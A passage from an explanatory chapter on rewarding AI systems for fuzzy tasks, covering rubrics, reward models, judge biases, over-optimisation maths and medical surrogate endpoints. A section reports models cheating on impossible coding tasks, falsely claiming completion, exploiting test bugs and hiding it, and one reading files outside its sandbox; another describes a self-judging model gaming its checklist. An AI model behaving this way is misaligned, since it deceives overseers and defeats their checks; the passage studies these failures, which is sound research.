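With the smaller judge, a better checklist raised the score by more than seven points. But a good checklist could not make up for a poor judge. When the untrained policy judged with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the score stayed at 73.8%.

### Replacing the judge with a reference answer

A model judge takes a lot of compute to run and is easy to mislead, and a reference answer can sometimes take its place. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to pick out the key points of each prompt and, for each point, list a few short keywords from the reference answer. During training, a program computes a content score by looking for these keywords in the policy's response and checking whether they appear in the same order. Other small programs compute a style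 score by checking features such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of the two scores.

For each key point, the content score is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that both texts contain in the same order, divided by the length of the longer keyword list. If the reference has the keywords "placebo, 4%, drug, 3%" and a response swaps the figures to give "placebo, 3%, drug, 4%", the longest shared sequence has two keywords, such as "placebo, drug", so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. Swapping the figures therefore lowers the score, but giving them correctly and then concluding that the drug causes heart attacks would not lower it.

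Jiang and colleagues also tested their checks on the reference answers, much as *UI-Mate* requires a reference solution to pass. They discarded prompts whose reference answer scored below 0.7 on both content and style.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained with this method on 10,000 prompts averaged 31.1 on five benchmarks of open-ended instructions. Training with a reward model gave 28.8, and training with a rubric judge modelled on Gunjal and colleagues' method gave 28.3, so rubrics had no advantage over a reward model in this comparison. Training the model to imitate 100,000 reference answers gave 30.5, slightly less than the new method, but used ten times as much data.

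### Passing on more than a score

A rubric produces separate verdicts, which most training methods reduce to one number. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of that information. Its policy writes complete interactive web applications, such as small games, from a user's request.

The training environment checks each application in stages. An application scores 0 if its format or source code is invalid, and 0.1 if the code is valid but would fail when it runs. An application that passes these checks scores between 0.2 and 1, based on a rubric of the functions it should have. A working application with several missing features therefore always scores higher than an attractive one that doesn't run.

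The environment also identifies the code that probably caused each failure. When a response is worse than its group's average, the update penalizes that code up to three times as heavily as the rest. When it is better, the update reinforces code without known faults slightly more than the suspect code.

After imitation training, the model passed 26.85% of the tasks in MiniAppBench, a benchmark of such applications. Reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward, given only when an application met every criterion, raised this to 27.00%. The graded reward reached 33.00%, and adding the information about faulty code reached 41.25%. All three versions used functional rubrics, so much of the difference came from how the environment used its verdicts. Penalising faulty code even in better-than-average responses gave only 37.00%, probably because the penalty counteracted the signal that those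 responses were good overall. The gains were uneven, and the pass rate for applications classed as tools fell from 31.58% to 24.14%.

### Fixed and revised criteria

All four of these training studies fixed their criteria in advance. This makes scores comparable throughout training, as long as the judge stays the same. But it also leaves loopholes open while the policy has thousands of chances to find them. Fixed criteria also become less useful as the policy improves. Once every summary of the heart trial states the main result, half the rubric's weight goes to a criterion that no longer separates good summaries from bad ones.

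A trainer can instead revise the rubric as new mistakes appear. Chen and colleagues describe building rubrics from a model's past failures or from the differences between competing responses. They also cite Gupta and colleagues, who found that fixed rubrics approximate complex reward functions poorly. Gunjal and colleagues suggest changing the rubric's weights during training to emphasize correctness first and style later, but they did not test this. Revising a rubric could plausibly help, but none of the four studies compares a fixed rubric with a revised one.

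Revising a rubric makes progress harder to measure. Summary B's score dropped from 0.8 to 0.53 when the trainer added a criterion, even though the summary was the same. To check whether scores fell because the rubric got stricter or the policy got worse, a trainer can score the same old responses with both versions of the rubric. People should also judge some of those responses directly, in case the new criteria no longer match what they want.

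Letting the policy influence its own standards is especially risky. Dash and colleagues used one model as both policy and judge, with a fixed checklist. Its measured reward rose while its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. Although the wording of the checklist never changed, the model learned to approve nearly every item whether or not the response met it, which the researchers call "always-yes collapse". Adding labelled examples for the judge and a penalty for approving items in failed responses prevented the collapse, and the best such run reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

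### Cheating on tests and false reports of completion

A model can also hack its reward by cheating on the check or falsely reporting success. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 45% rate of attempted cheating for Claude Opus 4.7 and, from a different test, a 29% rate of falsely reporting completion for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic ran its test both with and without an instruction not to cheat. A blog post, *I Read All 232 Pages of the Opus 4.7 System Card*, reproduces the rates on impossible coding tasks:

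| Model | Default | With an instruction not to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

The instruction helped every model, Opus 4.7 most, but the default rate hardly varied between models. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per figure. If so, 45% and 37.5% differ by only three attempts, and small differences in the table mean little.

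The instruction also doesn't always help. The web page *Reward Hacking* reports that on impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the instruction cut Mythos Preview's cheating from 13.3% to 3.8%. But Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction (31.6%) than with a neutral prompt (24.0%).

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* reports that the previous model, GPT-5.4, lied about finishing the impossible task in only 7% of samples, so the newer and more capable model was much less honest in this case.

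Later models show no steady trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than any publicly available model it had tested before. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* describes how the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of the values reliable. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6*, reports that the model has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding work.

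By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, by exploiting a weakness in the sandbox.

A test can encourage cheating. Suppose a task is impossible, the trainer catches 70% of cheating attempts, and an undetected cheat scores 1, while a caught cheat and an honest admission of failure both score 0. Cheating then scores 0.3 on average and honesty scores 0. The trainer could give 0.4 for an honest admission, but on a difficult task that the policy can solve 30% of the time, giving up would then score higher on average than trying. It is safer to give this reward only on tasks that the trainer knows are impossible.

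Another option is to score a caught cheat at −1, which lowers the average score for cheating to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. This works only while the trainer catches most cheats. If the policy learns to hide them and the trainer catches just 40%, cheating averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is again higher than the score for admitting failure.

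## Learning the objective from human and model judgements

A magazine editor can often tell which of two opening paragraphs is better without being able to say why. If she wrote a rubric, it would probably leave out much of what she responds to, and a policy trained on it would not learn those things. A trainer can instead fit a reward model to thousands of such choices between paragraphs.

### From comparisons to a reward

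The usual link between a reward model's scores and people's choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. If 100 editors compare two paragraphs and 75 choose A, the best fit puts A ahead by ln(75/25), or about 1.1.

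Most pairs get only one vote, so the model has to learn from patterns across many pairs. As Liu and colleagues describe, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The correction is small if the model already scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, but much larger if it scores that response 2 points below, which gives the person's choice a probability of only 12%. The trained model can score responses that nobody has compared.

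The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change its result. A reward model can therefore rank two paragraphs without showing whether either is good enough to publish. Some disagreements are also lost in the scores. If half the editors love paragraph A and the other half hate it, A and B may get equal fitted scores, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

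Once the reward model is ready, the trainer looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the policy before this stage of training and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses that the new policy writes. If each of those responses has become ten times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

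### A language model as the reward model

An ordinary reward model scores a response without reasoning about it first, whereas a strong language model can reason in writing before it gives a score. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) uses the name RLLM for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the main judge was the much larger Qwen3-32B. The judge was trained on many maths problems whose answers are hard to check with simple programs. The policy wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled them right or wrong. The judge received a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label. After training on 18,774 examples, the judge scored the policy's attempts at 3,000 problems without seeing any reference answers.

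| Source of the policy's reward | Average on five maths competitions |
| --- | --- |
| None (the policy before training) | 35.20% |
| Best of three ordinary reward models | 36.12% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, judging its own answers | 38.84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with no extra training | 41.29% |
| Qwen3-32B, with no extra training | 41.88% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on another model's answers | 40.41% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.41% |

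The competitions have known answers, so the policy got better at maths and not just at getting high scores from the judge. Size doesn't fully explain the advantage over ordinary reward models, since those had 7 or 8 billion parameters and the policy did better when it judged itself than when they judged it. Having the judge write out its reasoning isn't enough either. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did this, but the policy it trained reached only 35.67%.

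The judge trained on another model's answers did worse than the same judge with no extra training. It had become better at judging that model's answers but not the policy's. One of the ordinary reward models topped a public ranking of reward models but improved the policy by less than a point. Both results are reasons to test a judge on responses from the policy it will train.

The evidence on fuzzy tasks is thinner. In the fuzzy-task experiment, Qwen3-1.7B compared pairs of its own responses to ordinary chat prompts, without special training as a judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge picks a model's responses over a fixed rival's. On this test, Qwen3-1.7B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 43.9% after training, compared with 43.0% when it was trained with the best ordinary reward model. In creative writing, training with an ordinary reward model worked slightly better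 than RLLM. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded these tests, so the policy may partly have learned to write what model judges rate highly.

### Measuring a judge's biases

If a judge favours bullet points, the policy will learn to write them. The most direct way to find such a preference is to change one feature of a response while keeping the content the same. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 this way. Some pairs of responses differed only in formatting, and in others one response was nearly three times as long without saying more. In this table, 0 means no preference, and +1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer response.

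| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73% of the time.

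Longer answers are sometimes better, so *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, compares the judges' preference for length with that of human raters. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. When people called a pair a tie but the judge chose a winner, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time.

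A judge may also favour whichever response comes first. A trainer can detect this by showing each pair in both orders. When the judges in *PRIMEAPE* compared overall quality, they chose whichever response was shown first in both orders for 16.4% of pairs, and whichever was shown second for 5.4%. Soumik found almost no such bias, but tested for it with two identical responses, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. The *PRIMEAPE* result is probably the better guide for training, where the responses differ.

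Judging each pair of answers in both orders, and calling a tie when the verdicts conflict, removes much of the judge's position bias. Soumik combined this method with written reasoning and a short rubric, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human raters by 11.5 points, but only to 69.5%.

It is harder to show that a judge favours its own writing, because a strong model's answers may deserve their high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures how far a judge's scores for its own answers exceed the scores three other models give them, though those models may have biases of their own. It reports that a response's style influences the judge's bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, using questions that the judge got wrong. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer 40% of the time, but also prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable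 model 38% of the time. Only the extra two points would count as self-preference. The rest would come from the difficulty of the questions.

### Over-optimisation

Even a judge with no consistent bias becomes misleading when a trainer or a policy searches for high scores. *Over-optimisation* means pursuing a proxy, such as the judge's score, so hard that the true objective stops improving or gets worse.

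Suppose the true quality Q of a response and the judge's error E are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score, S = Q + E, has variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. A trainer generates 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve is 2.51 on average, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. To find how much of this is quality, the trainer can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for a proxy with independent noise. With both means at zero, it is

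E[Q | S = s] = s · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)).

The two variances are equal here, so half the winning score is quality and half is error. The true gain is only about 1.77.

| Responses generated | Average winning score | True gain | True gain with a perfect judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

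As the trainer searches harder, the score overstates quality by a growing margin, but quality keeps rising too.

This changes if the judge sometimes makes very large errors. Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge add 20 points, and that these responses are otherwise ordinary. Any search that finds such a response will select it. A search of 100 responses has about a 10% chance of finding one, which lowers the true gain from 1.77 to about 1.6. With 1,000 responses the chance is 63%, and the true gain is only about 1.0. The larger search therefore gives a worse result, even though the judge's average score for the selected response is far higher.

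A distribution has *heavy tails* if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors in a score are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, the gain in true quality shrinks to zero as the trainer demands higher scores. This happens because very high scores then almost always come from large errors. If the errors have light tails, expected quality rises without limit, provided quality itself has no upper bound.

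A KL penalty does not reliably prevent a policy from exploiting a judge's errors. Suppose the judge mistakenly gives some response a score of one million, and the starting policy writes it once in 100 million attempts. A policy that writes it once in 10,000 attempts gains about 100 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is less than 0.001, because the other 9,999 attempts are the same as before.

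Best-of-n is less exposed to large reward errors, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), because the winning score grows only slowly with the number of responses. A trainer can also cap the reward, for example with a scale from 0 to 10. This stops one error from outweighing everything else, but a policy may still find responses that score 10 without deserving it.

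It is unclear how often real judges have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 generated texts with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A direct search for texts with extreme scores found no scores large enough to matter. But the proofs about quality assume independent errors, and the researchers doubt that real errors are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when quality and error both have light tails, but they also construct a heavy-tailed example in which over-optimisation occurs.

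### Experiments on over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" preferences, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on these preferences. They then optimised GPT-3-style policies against a proxy and scored the results with the large model. As the policies moved away from their starting point, their scores from the large model rose and then fell.

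If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain from best-of-n closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. By d = 4 it has all disappeared. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any that the proxy saw in training. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because quality would keep rising if those were the only errors.

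Larger proxies and more data both helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty did little more than stop training earlier. It didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting policy, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data affects the result. They found that the true gain grows roughly in proportion to

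√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the trainer allows. The smaller quantity sets the limit, so letting the policy move further is useful only if there are enough comparisons to support it. More data helps slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. A formula using ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

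Judges that reason in writing are also vulnerable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies with small judges and checked the results with a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B. All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from the judges that trained them. The larger judge's scores fell very low for policies trained with judges that scored without reasoning. Its scores peaked higher and fell less for policies whose judges reasoned first.

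### Looking good without being good

In all of these experiments, one model's preferences define what is good. A more basic objection is that human preferences may be the wrong target. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed practising alignment on jobs such as health advice. In response, John Wentworth predicted that human feedback alone would produce systems designed to look good to their supervisors without being good. He expected such projects to give impressive demonstrations, which would make the failure harder to notice.

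Wentworth compared the trainer to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but not what the clauses do, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. Wentworth expected that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually get a much better one. Cotra agreed that looking good without being good was a major problem, but disagreed that it would probably be too hard to solve, since few people had yet tried.

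In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and said that developers can't run RLHF for long before the policy learns to game the reward model. He also asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke.

Preference training appears to have worked on fuzzy tasks that people judge well. Bowkis and colleagues credit it with much of the quality of models' writing, and DeepSeek used preference reward models for general helpfulness to train R1, alongside verifiers for maths and code. Making the audience laugh is most of a joke's objective, so a joke that seems good to the audience usually is good. But a patient may like health advice that doesn't work. Summaries fall in between, because readers can judge whether a summary is clear but need to read the article to judge whether it is accurate.

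In the best-of-100 example, averaging the scores of four judges with independent errors reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.25 and raises the true gain from 1.77 to 2.24. If all four judges make the same errors, the gain stays at 1.77. Preference training is therefore much better suited to writing than to hard-to-supervise tasks.

### What to monitor

The judge's score nearly always rises during training, so a rising score is weak evidence that the policy is improving. A trainer can check for over-optimisation by collecting fresh human ratings, comparing several judges and tracking how far the policy has moved from the starting model.

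To check a model judge, human raters should score responses from the current policy without knowing the judge's scores. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes such a check, in which three researchers rated how harmful 150 responses were. The judge's ranking matched theirs about as well as their rankings matched one another (a correlation of 0.83 against 0.82). But it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than they did, so the researchers used its scores to track changes during training but not to measure the absolute level of harm.

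The sample should include the highest-scoring responses, because those have the most influence on training. If a judge ranks 990 of 1,000 responses correctly but puts ten bad ones at the top, it will agree well with people overall, yet a best-of-1,000 search will always choose a bad one. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit of how well a judge's ranking matches true quality at the top of a pool. The audit needs responses whose true quality is known, which may be hard to obtain on a fuzzy task.

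Developers can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons from paid raters or, after release, from users. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning predicts that splitting the same training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds a gain proportional to ln k, so four rounds would add twice as much as two. They derived this prediction under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

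Another warning sign is that judges who used to give similar scores now differ widely, which may mean the policy is writing responses that they can't assess well. Continued agreement doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like themselves, so judges from one family may all give the same bad response high scores. It makes sense to use judges from different families and to keep one judge out of the reward.

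The distance from the starting model, usually measured as KL divergence, helps a trainer decide when to stop. The trainer can save versions of the policy at several distances, have people rate each one, and go back to the last version before the ratings fell. The right distance is different for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement. The average distance can also be small even when a few rare responses have enormous scores, so someone should read the highest-scoring responses individually.

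## Choosing a downstream quantity to stand for a fuzzy objective

A company's culture document describes how its managers want staff to work and treat one another. Nobody can say exactly what makes such a document good, and a panel of judges might pick the version that sounds most inspiring. But a good document should change how people work, which may eventually affect the company's profit, which an accountant can measure. Someone who judges the document by profit is using profit as a *downstream quantity*, a measurable later effect of an output, used to judge that output.

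Charlie Griffin gives this example in his note *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* and makes the same point about AI research. It is hard to tell whether an idea is good by reading it, but a good idea eventually improves benchmark results. People who disagree about what makes a document or an idea good can still agree on how to measure its effects, and a developer can use those effects as a reward in training. But they have to wait for the effects and trust that these reflect what they wanted.

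### Following the effects of an output

Profit is only one of the effects a culture document might have. Someone choosing between them can work through six steps:

1. Write down the objective in words before looking at what data is available. Here it might be that people work well together and the company does better as a result.
2. Draw the causal chain from the output to the objective. Staff read the document, some start reporting problems earlier, fewer projects go wrong, fewer people quit, and profit rises.
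3. List something measurable at each step.
4. Compare these measures on closeness to the objective, delay, noise, cost and ease of manipulation.
5. Look for ways the document could help or harm people without affecting the measure, and for ways to improve the measure without helping anyone.
6. Check the chosen measure against past cases where the final result is known.

For the culture document, the comparison might look like this:

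| Measure | Closeness | Delay | Noise | Cost | Ease of manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of staff who open the document | Low | Days | Low | Low | High |
| Survey on whether staff report problems early | Medium | 3 months | Medium | Medium | High |
| Share of staff who stay for a year | Medium | 1 year | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Profit | High | 2 years | High | Low | Medium |

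The number of people who open the document is the quickest measure, but it is nearly worthless because a manager can get everyone to open it by sending a stern email. Profit is harder to fake, although accountants have some freedom in deciding which year a cost belongs to. But profit also depends on interest rates, competitors and luck, which can easily hide the document's effect.

### How many companies a trial needs

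Suppose a culture document raises profit by 0.5% on average, while profit varies between companies with a standard deviation of 10%. A company that uses the document then has about a 52% chance of making more profit than the average company without it, compared with 50% if the document had no effect. Observing a single company's profit therefore gives almost no information about whether the document works.

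A trial would give the document to a random half of a large group of companies. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for its size. If σ is the standard deviation and δ the effect, a trial with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the effect needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 · (σ/δ)²

companies in each group. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Here σ/δ is 10/0.5 = 20, so the trial needs about 16 × 400 = 6,400 companies per group, or 12,800 altogether. Halving the effect would quadruple that number.

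A much smaller trial can mislead. With 100 companies per group, the difference in average profit has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, nearly three times the true effect. The trial would produce a statistically significant result only about 6% of the time, and about one in six of those results would point in the wrong direction. A significant result in the right direction would overestimate the effect, at 2.8 percentage points or more, over five times its real size.

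Researchers can remove some of the noise by adjusting for each company's profit before the trial. If past profit has a correlation of 0.9 with later profit, it explains 81% of the variance in later profit, so the trial needs only 19% as many companies, or about 1,200 per group.

Benchmarks make research ideas easier to test. By the same formula, detecting a rise in a model's score from 70% to 71% takes about 33,600 questions for each version of the model. About 3,900 are enough if both versions answer the same questions and their results differ on only 5% of them. A laboratory can run those in an afternoon, though it may also have to train each version several times, because chance affects training too.

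### Trading closeness for less noise

An earlier, less noisy measure may be a better guide than one closer to the objective. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a measure as the correlation between its observed effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome. This equals

ρ / √(1 + N/V).

Here ρ is the correlation, across many experiments, between true effects on the measure and true effects on the outcome. N is the variance of the noise in the new experiment, and V is the variance of the measure's true effects across experiments. A larger trial reduces N but leaves ρ and V unchanged.

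Suppose a consulting firm wants to choose between culture documents by their effect on long-run profit. It could use first-year profit, with ρ = 0.9, or the share of staff who stay, with ρ = 0.6. Suppose also that first-year profit is much noisier than the share of staff who stay.

| Measure | Quality with 100 companies per group | Quality with 2,400 per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-year profit | 0.9/√(1 + 24) = 0.18 | 0.9/√(1 + 1) = 0.64 |
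| Share of staff who stay | 0.6/√(1 + 3) = 0.30 | 0.6/√(1 + 0.125) = 0.57 |

The firm should look at staff retention in the small trial and at profit in the large one. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports the same conflict in real data, where measures that were more sensitive in the short term were worse at detecting changes in the long-term metric.

If the real outcome is available but noisy, it can be combined with the proxy. Chou, who works at Netflix, takes a weighted average of the two and gives the real outcome more weight as the experiment grows. He also shows that a company with a good proxy should run more and smaller experiments than one with a poor proxy.

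### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, because trials that count deaths are slow and need many patients. They often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a measure is a surrogate for a true outcome only if a valid test of whether a treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome.

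To make this practical, he requires that the measure predict the outcome and that it capture the treatment's whole effect. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome, the second requirement is roughly

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Patients with the same surrogate measurements should have the same estimated risk, whichever treatment they received. A cancer drug that shrinks tumours but is also toxic fails this requirement, because two patients with equally small tumours face different risks if only one took the drug.

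Whether a surrogate is valid depends on the treatment. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may work as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs, but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, staff retention might be a fair surrogate for profit when comparing documents about how managers treat people, but a poor one for a document about cutting waste, which could raise profit without affecting retention.

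Even when a surrogate correlates strongly with an outcome, improving the surrogate may not improve the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on cancer trials, notes that candidate surrogates usually predict outcomes for individual patients but more rarely predict how a treatment will affect those outcomes. Patients whose tumours disappear may live longer partly because they were healthier to begin with, and in that case a drug that makes more tumours disappear won't necessarily extend lives.

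### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s.

The researchers first gave patients one or more of three drugs and checked their heartbeats with a portable monitor. Of 2,309 patients, 1,727 had their extra beats suppressed, and only these patients went on to the main trial, where a random draw decided who received the drug and who received a placebo. The drugs had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate in every patient in the comparison. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

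| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs multiplied the death rate by about 2.5, or roughly one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

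The monitors correctly showed that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, so noise in the surrogate does not explain the additional deaths. If the extra beats had only been a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have done nothing. Since more patients died, the drugs must have harmed them in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture. The final paper's abstract, reproduced in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes the mechanism as unknown.

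The failure also applies only to particular patients and treatments. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for extending the result to many other heart conditions, when everyone in the trial had recently had a heart attack. But the trial shows that a sensible causal story and a measured improvement in the surrogate are not enough to establish a benefit. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* cites a similar failure in osteoporosis, where fluoride treatment made bones denser but increased the number of fractures.

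### Combining early measures in a surrogate index

One early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. The method needs data from an experiment that is too recent to show the long-term outcome, and older data that includes both the early measures and the long-term outcome but need not include the treatment. A researcher uses the older data to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measures, then applies it to everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

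Suppose that in older data on companies, each extra percentage point of staff retention predicts 0.2% more profit, and each extra point in the share of projects finished on time predicts 0.05% more. In a new trial, a culture document raises retention by 1 point and on-time projects by 6 points. The index then predicts a rise in profit of

1 × 0.2% + 6 × 0.05% = 0.5%.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

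- *Unconfoundedness*: after allowing for known differences, the companies that received the document would otherwise have done as well as the others. Random assignment takes care of this.
- *Surrogacy*: the early measures together meet Prentice's criterion, so the document affects profit only through them.
- *Comparability*: companies with the same early results and background go on to earn the same profit, on average, in the older data as in the trial.

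Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested with the two datasets the method uses. Adding early measures can make surrogacy more believable. Their example is an advertisement that gets many clicks but interests nobody in the product. It would look successful if judged by clicks alone, but also measuring time spent on the seller's website would probably reveal the problem.

Hidden common causes are harder to deal with. If good managers both keep their staff and make better investments, the older data would exaggerate how much retention itself raises profit, and a document that merely persuaded people to stay would get too much credit. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such confounding can produce a *surrogate paradox*, where a change improves short-term engagement with a service but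 reduces long-term retention.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Researchers had followed 5,445 people there for nine years and found that the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set the long-term results aside and tried to predict them from the early ones, using a formula fitted to 13,725 people in three other parts of California.

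| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the average effect so far was nearly twice as large. The programme encouraged people to take any job they could find, and its effect was large at first and then faded. With less than a year of data, the index was far too low. The close match at six quarters is also partly luck, because this is only one programme and the nine-year figure has a standard error of 1.2 points. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have worked in several studies of the same kind of programme.

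### What online experiments show about early results

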